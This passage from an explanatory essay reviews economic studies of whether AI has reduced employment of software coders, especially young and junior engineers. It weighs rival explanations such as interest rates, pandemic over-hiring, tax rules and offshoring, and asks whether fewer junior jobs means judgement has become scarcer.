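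The finding is weak evidence alone because the unexposed group includes cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, whose job market differs from that of programmers in many ways besides AI. But the timing matches other results. Entry into exposed jobs diverged from entry into unexposed ones in 2024. According to the Stanford dashboard, the declines in the ADP data also became statistically significant in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and earlier declines probably had other causes. Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so if AI caused the first part of the slowdown, it did so mainly through code completion and chat, or through employers' expectations of what AI would do next.

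### How the Federal Reserve economists built their comparison

These studies compare groups of workers, so they don't show whether software employment as a whole is growing. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, addresses that question. It defines "coders" as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, including software developers, programmers and web developers. Coders made up about 3.7% of US employment in 2022.

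In the Current Population Survey, coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and 3.9 percentage points more slowly afterwards, which leaves growth of about 1% a year. Some of that slowdown could have come from the industries that employ coders. To separate the two, Crane and Soto calculated how coder employment would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders on its staff:

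counterfactual growth = Σ sᵢ·gᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of all coders who work in industry i, and gᵢ is the growth of that industry's employment, excluding coders. If 60% of coders work in software services, where employment grows by 5%, and 40% work in banks, where it grows by 1%, coder employment should grow by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4%. If it grows by only 1%, something specific to coders has lowered growth by 2.4 percentage points.

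After ChatGPT's release, annual growth in actual coder employment fell by about 3.2 points relative to this counterfactual. Slower growth in the industries therefore explains only about 0.7 of the 3.9 points. Crane and Soto calculate that three years after the release, there were roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs than there would otherwise have been. They don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of the people affected would have found other work, possibly using some of the same skills.

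The method removes changes that affect whole industries and attributes whatever remains to something about coders, which could be AI or something else, so it is less specific than a comparison with a world without AI, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor call it. It also misses any effect that AI has on an industry's total employment. Coders were already falling behind the counterfactual by about one point a year before ChatGPT, so the 3.2 points measure how much faster they fell behind afterwards.

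The same calculation showed no consistent change after ChatGPT's release in occupations with little exposure to AI, which supports the estimate. However, the estimate depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made that group about a quarter smaller or larger, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance.

Employment may not be growing for every group of coders. ADP Research reported that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in the household survey. The sources differ in whom they cover and how they classify jobs. If employment is still growing, that fits the argument that cheaper software can raise demand for engineers. TPRI (2026), a Boston University research group, says this happened after earlier improvements in developers' tools.

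### Programmers and software developers

US statistics count programmers, who mainly write code, separately from software developers, whose job is broader. In 2022, programmers held about 0.3% of US jobs and developers about 1.4%. Comparing the two groups seems to directly test whether AI devalues writing code more than the rest of the job. If AI replaces code-writing and complements judgement, employment should fall for programmers and hold up for developers.

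This pattern began long before generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor believe AI has accelerated it, but they give no employment figures to support this.

A gap between programmer and developer employment, even a growing one, does not show that AI has hurt programmers more. Suppose that before ChatGPT, programmer employment fell by 3% a year and developer employment grew by 6%, and that afterwards programmer employment fell by 6% a year and developer employment grew by 3%. The gap would keep widening, but growth would have slowed by three points in both occupations, so AI may have affected them equally. Growth would have to slow more for programmers than for developers to show that code-writing had lost more value.

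When Crane and Soto left out software developers, the remaining coders still showed a similar slowdown. But that group includes web developers, database administrators and some scientists as well as programmers, so the result doesn't isolate people who only write code.

The job titles also don't cleanly separate coding from other work. Crane and Soto found from workers' own descriptions of their duties that developers code a great deal, even though the government's list of developers' tasks emphasises designing software and meeting clients. A company might also change a programmer's title to "software developer" without changing the work, and the statistics would record one fewer programmer and one more developer. The long decline in programmers is therefore reasonable evidence that employers wanted fewer people in narrow coding jobs, but weak evidence about what AI has added to the decline.

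### Other reasons to hire fewer young engineers

Several other changes happened at about the same time as ChatGPT's release. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have needed to cut back. A tax change that took effect in 2022 raised the immediate cost of developing software, and remote work made it easier to move jobs abroad.

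Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by adding characteristics of each occupation to their analysis. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. The estimates are from firms with records going back to 2018.

| Characteristics taken into account | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
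|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Taking education into account makes by far the largest difference. This may be because the pandemic disrupted schooling and left recent graduates less prepared, which would be an explanation other than AI. But AI may also be best at supplying the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case taking education into account would remove part of AI's own effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right, so AI's contribution could be much smaller than the headline gap suggests.

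Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, but the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from events before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how much software companies depend on cheap funding from investors. The more persuasive evidence is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Crane and Soto's counterfactual accounts for rates slowing whole industries, but not for companies that may have responded by cutting coders before other staff. A statistical test for sudden changes in their data found one in June 2022, three months after rates began to rise and five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test combined the end of the pandemic with a later change, and the gap in their data did not widen substantially until mid-2024.

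Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the fall in employment among young workers. In the ADP data, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. A simple correction would explain the first 13 points of that fall, which returned relative employment to its 2018–2019 level, but not the other 17. Crane and Soto found that total employment in the industries that rely most on coders was close to its pre-pandemic trend, which fits a correction after rapid hiring. But coders also became a smaller share of staff in those industries, which would not happen if the correction had affected all staff equally.

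The tax change required companies to spread deductions for research and development, including developers' salaries, over several years. Crane and Soto found a slowdown of about three points even in industries that employ relatively few coders, where the rule should matter less. Other studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether the change reduced research spending. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the same gap among young workers after excluding computer occupations.

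That exclusion is good evidence that the overall pattern is not only about technology jobs. It is much weaker evidence about why employment has declined among young developers, because it removes them from the analysis. AI could explain the decline among young accountants and receptionists even if tax rules and over-hiring explain much of the decline among young developers.

Offshoring is the hardest of these explanations to rule out for software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that cannot be done remotely, so offshoring cannot be the whole explanation, but most software work can be done from anywhere. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring in data from professional profiles and job advertisements. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's data, the effect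 of AI remained and that of remote work mostly disappeared. Crane and Soto's method cannot distinguish a US bank that moved its coding abroad from one that replaced its coders with AI, because both would employ fewer coders relative to other staff.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of junior and senior staff in the same firm helps control for shocks that affected both equally, but high interest rates or earlier over-hiring could have made a firm stop hiring juniors first. Anthropic's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers doesn't test these explanations individually. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within firms, their estimates became smaller and less stable. Under the rules they used in 2025, the decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs is now about 5% and no longer statistically significant, down from about 11% in the original version. Much of the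 gap may therefore come from differences between the firms that employ these workers.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies' explanations for their layoffs are weaker evidence than these comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several prominent layoffs and found likely causes other than AI for each. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible, but Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap, which owns Snapchat, cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April. However, an investor had been campaigning for lower costs, and many of the cuts were in a single division, augmented reality, rather than in programming jobs across the company. The press linked the 3,000 cuts that the software company Intuit announced in May to its new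 AI deals, but its chief executive said none of the cuts had to do with AI.

In one survey Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to say on their mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved. By late May 2026, only one company had said it was, and that company accounted for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers.

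The New York figure is probably too low, since a company that praises AI to investors may be reluctant to name it as a cause of layoffs on a legal form. More importantly, these notices cover only people who lose their jobs, not junior engineers who are never hired, and most of the change among young workers has come from slower hiring. So although false claims about layoffs are a good reason to distrust company announcements, they are weak evidence that AI has had no effect on employment.

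Expectations about AI can also affect hiring before AI does any of the work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, compared with 2% who had made them because of AI they had already introduced. Crane and Soto argue that if hiring and firing are expensive, a company that expects to need fewer coders in two years may stop hiring now. This hurts graduates looking for work even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. But because such a freeze reflects what managers believe about AI, it is very weak evidence of which skills AI has replaced.

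### Why fewer junior jobs need not mean that judgement is scarce

Even if AI caused the whole decline, employers could be cutting junior jobs without placing a higher value on judgement. AI may do small coding tasks more cheaply than a new graduate, so a company could hire fewer graduates and keep the same senior staff, doing the same work for the same pay. The junior share of its engineers would fall even though its need for judgement had not changed.

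If judgement were becoming scarcer, employers should compete for people who have it and raise their pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI. Among software developers, pay for 22- to 25-year-olds rose somewhat faster than for older workers for a time, possibly because employers cut back most on lower-paid hires. Crane and Soto saw no break in coders' average wages in 2022. These findings are evidence against a large rise in what employers pay for experience, but they are not conclusive, because salaries change slowly and the ADP figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which can make up much of a senior engineer's income.

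Some evidence does favour experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored jobs on how much they rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from documents, and on tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in jobs that rely more on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. Tacit knowledge here includes judgement, but also negotiation, coaching and the ability to repair machinery. The study also compares occupations, so it doesn't show which senior engineers employers want most.

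Senior engineers also have knowledge specific to their company, which makes them hard to replace even if their judgement is ordinary. Existing staff benefit further when companies both hire and dismiss fewer people, as US employers have done since 2022. Newcomers then have fewer openings, while those already employed keep their jobs whether or not their skills have become more valuable.

The studies also define seniority differently. The payroll study uses age, so a 45-year-old in a first programming job counts as experienced, while Hosseini and Lichtinger use job level. Neither measures how well people make decisions. Anthropic's hiring has also moved towards senior engineers, but its interviewers' notes don't measure this either.

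Engineers who change employers could provide a better test, because they take their judgement with them but leave behind most of their knowledge of a particular company. If companies are competing for judgement, experienced engineers should be getting more outside offers, at higher pay, than similar engineers did before. If senior employment is growing mainly because senior engineers stay in their jobs, employers may value their knowledge of the company more than their judgement about software.
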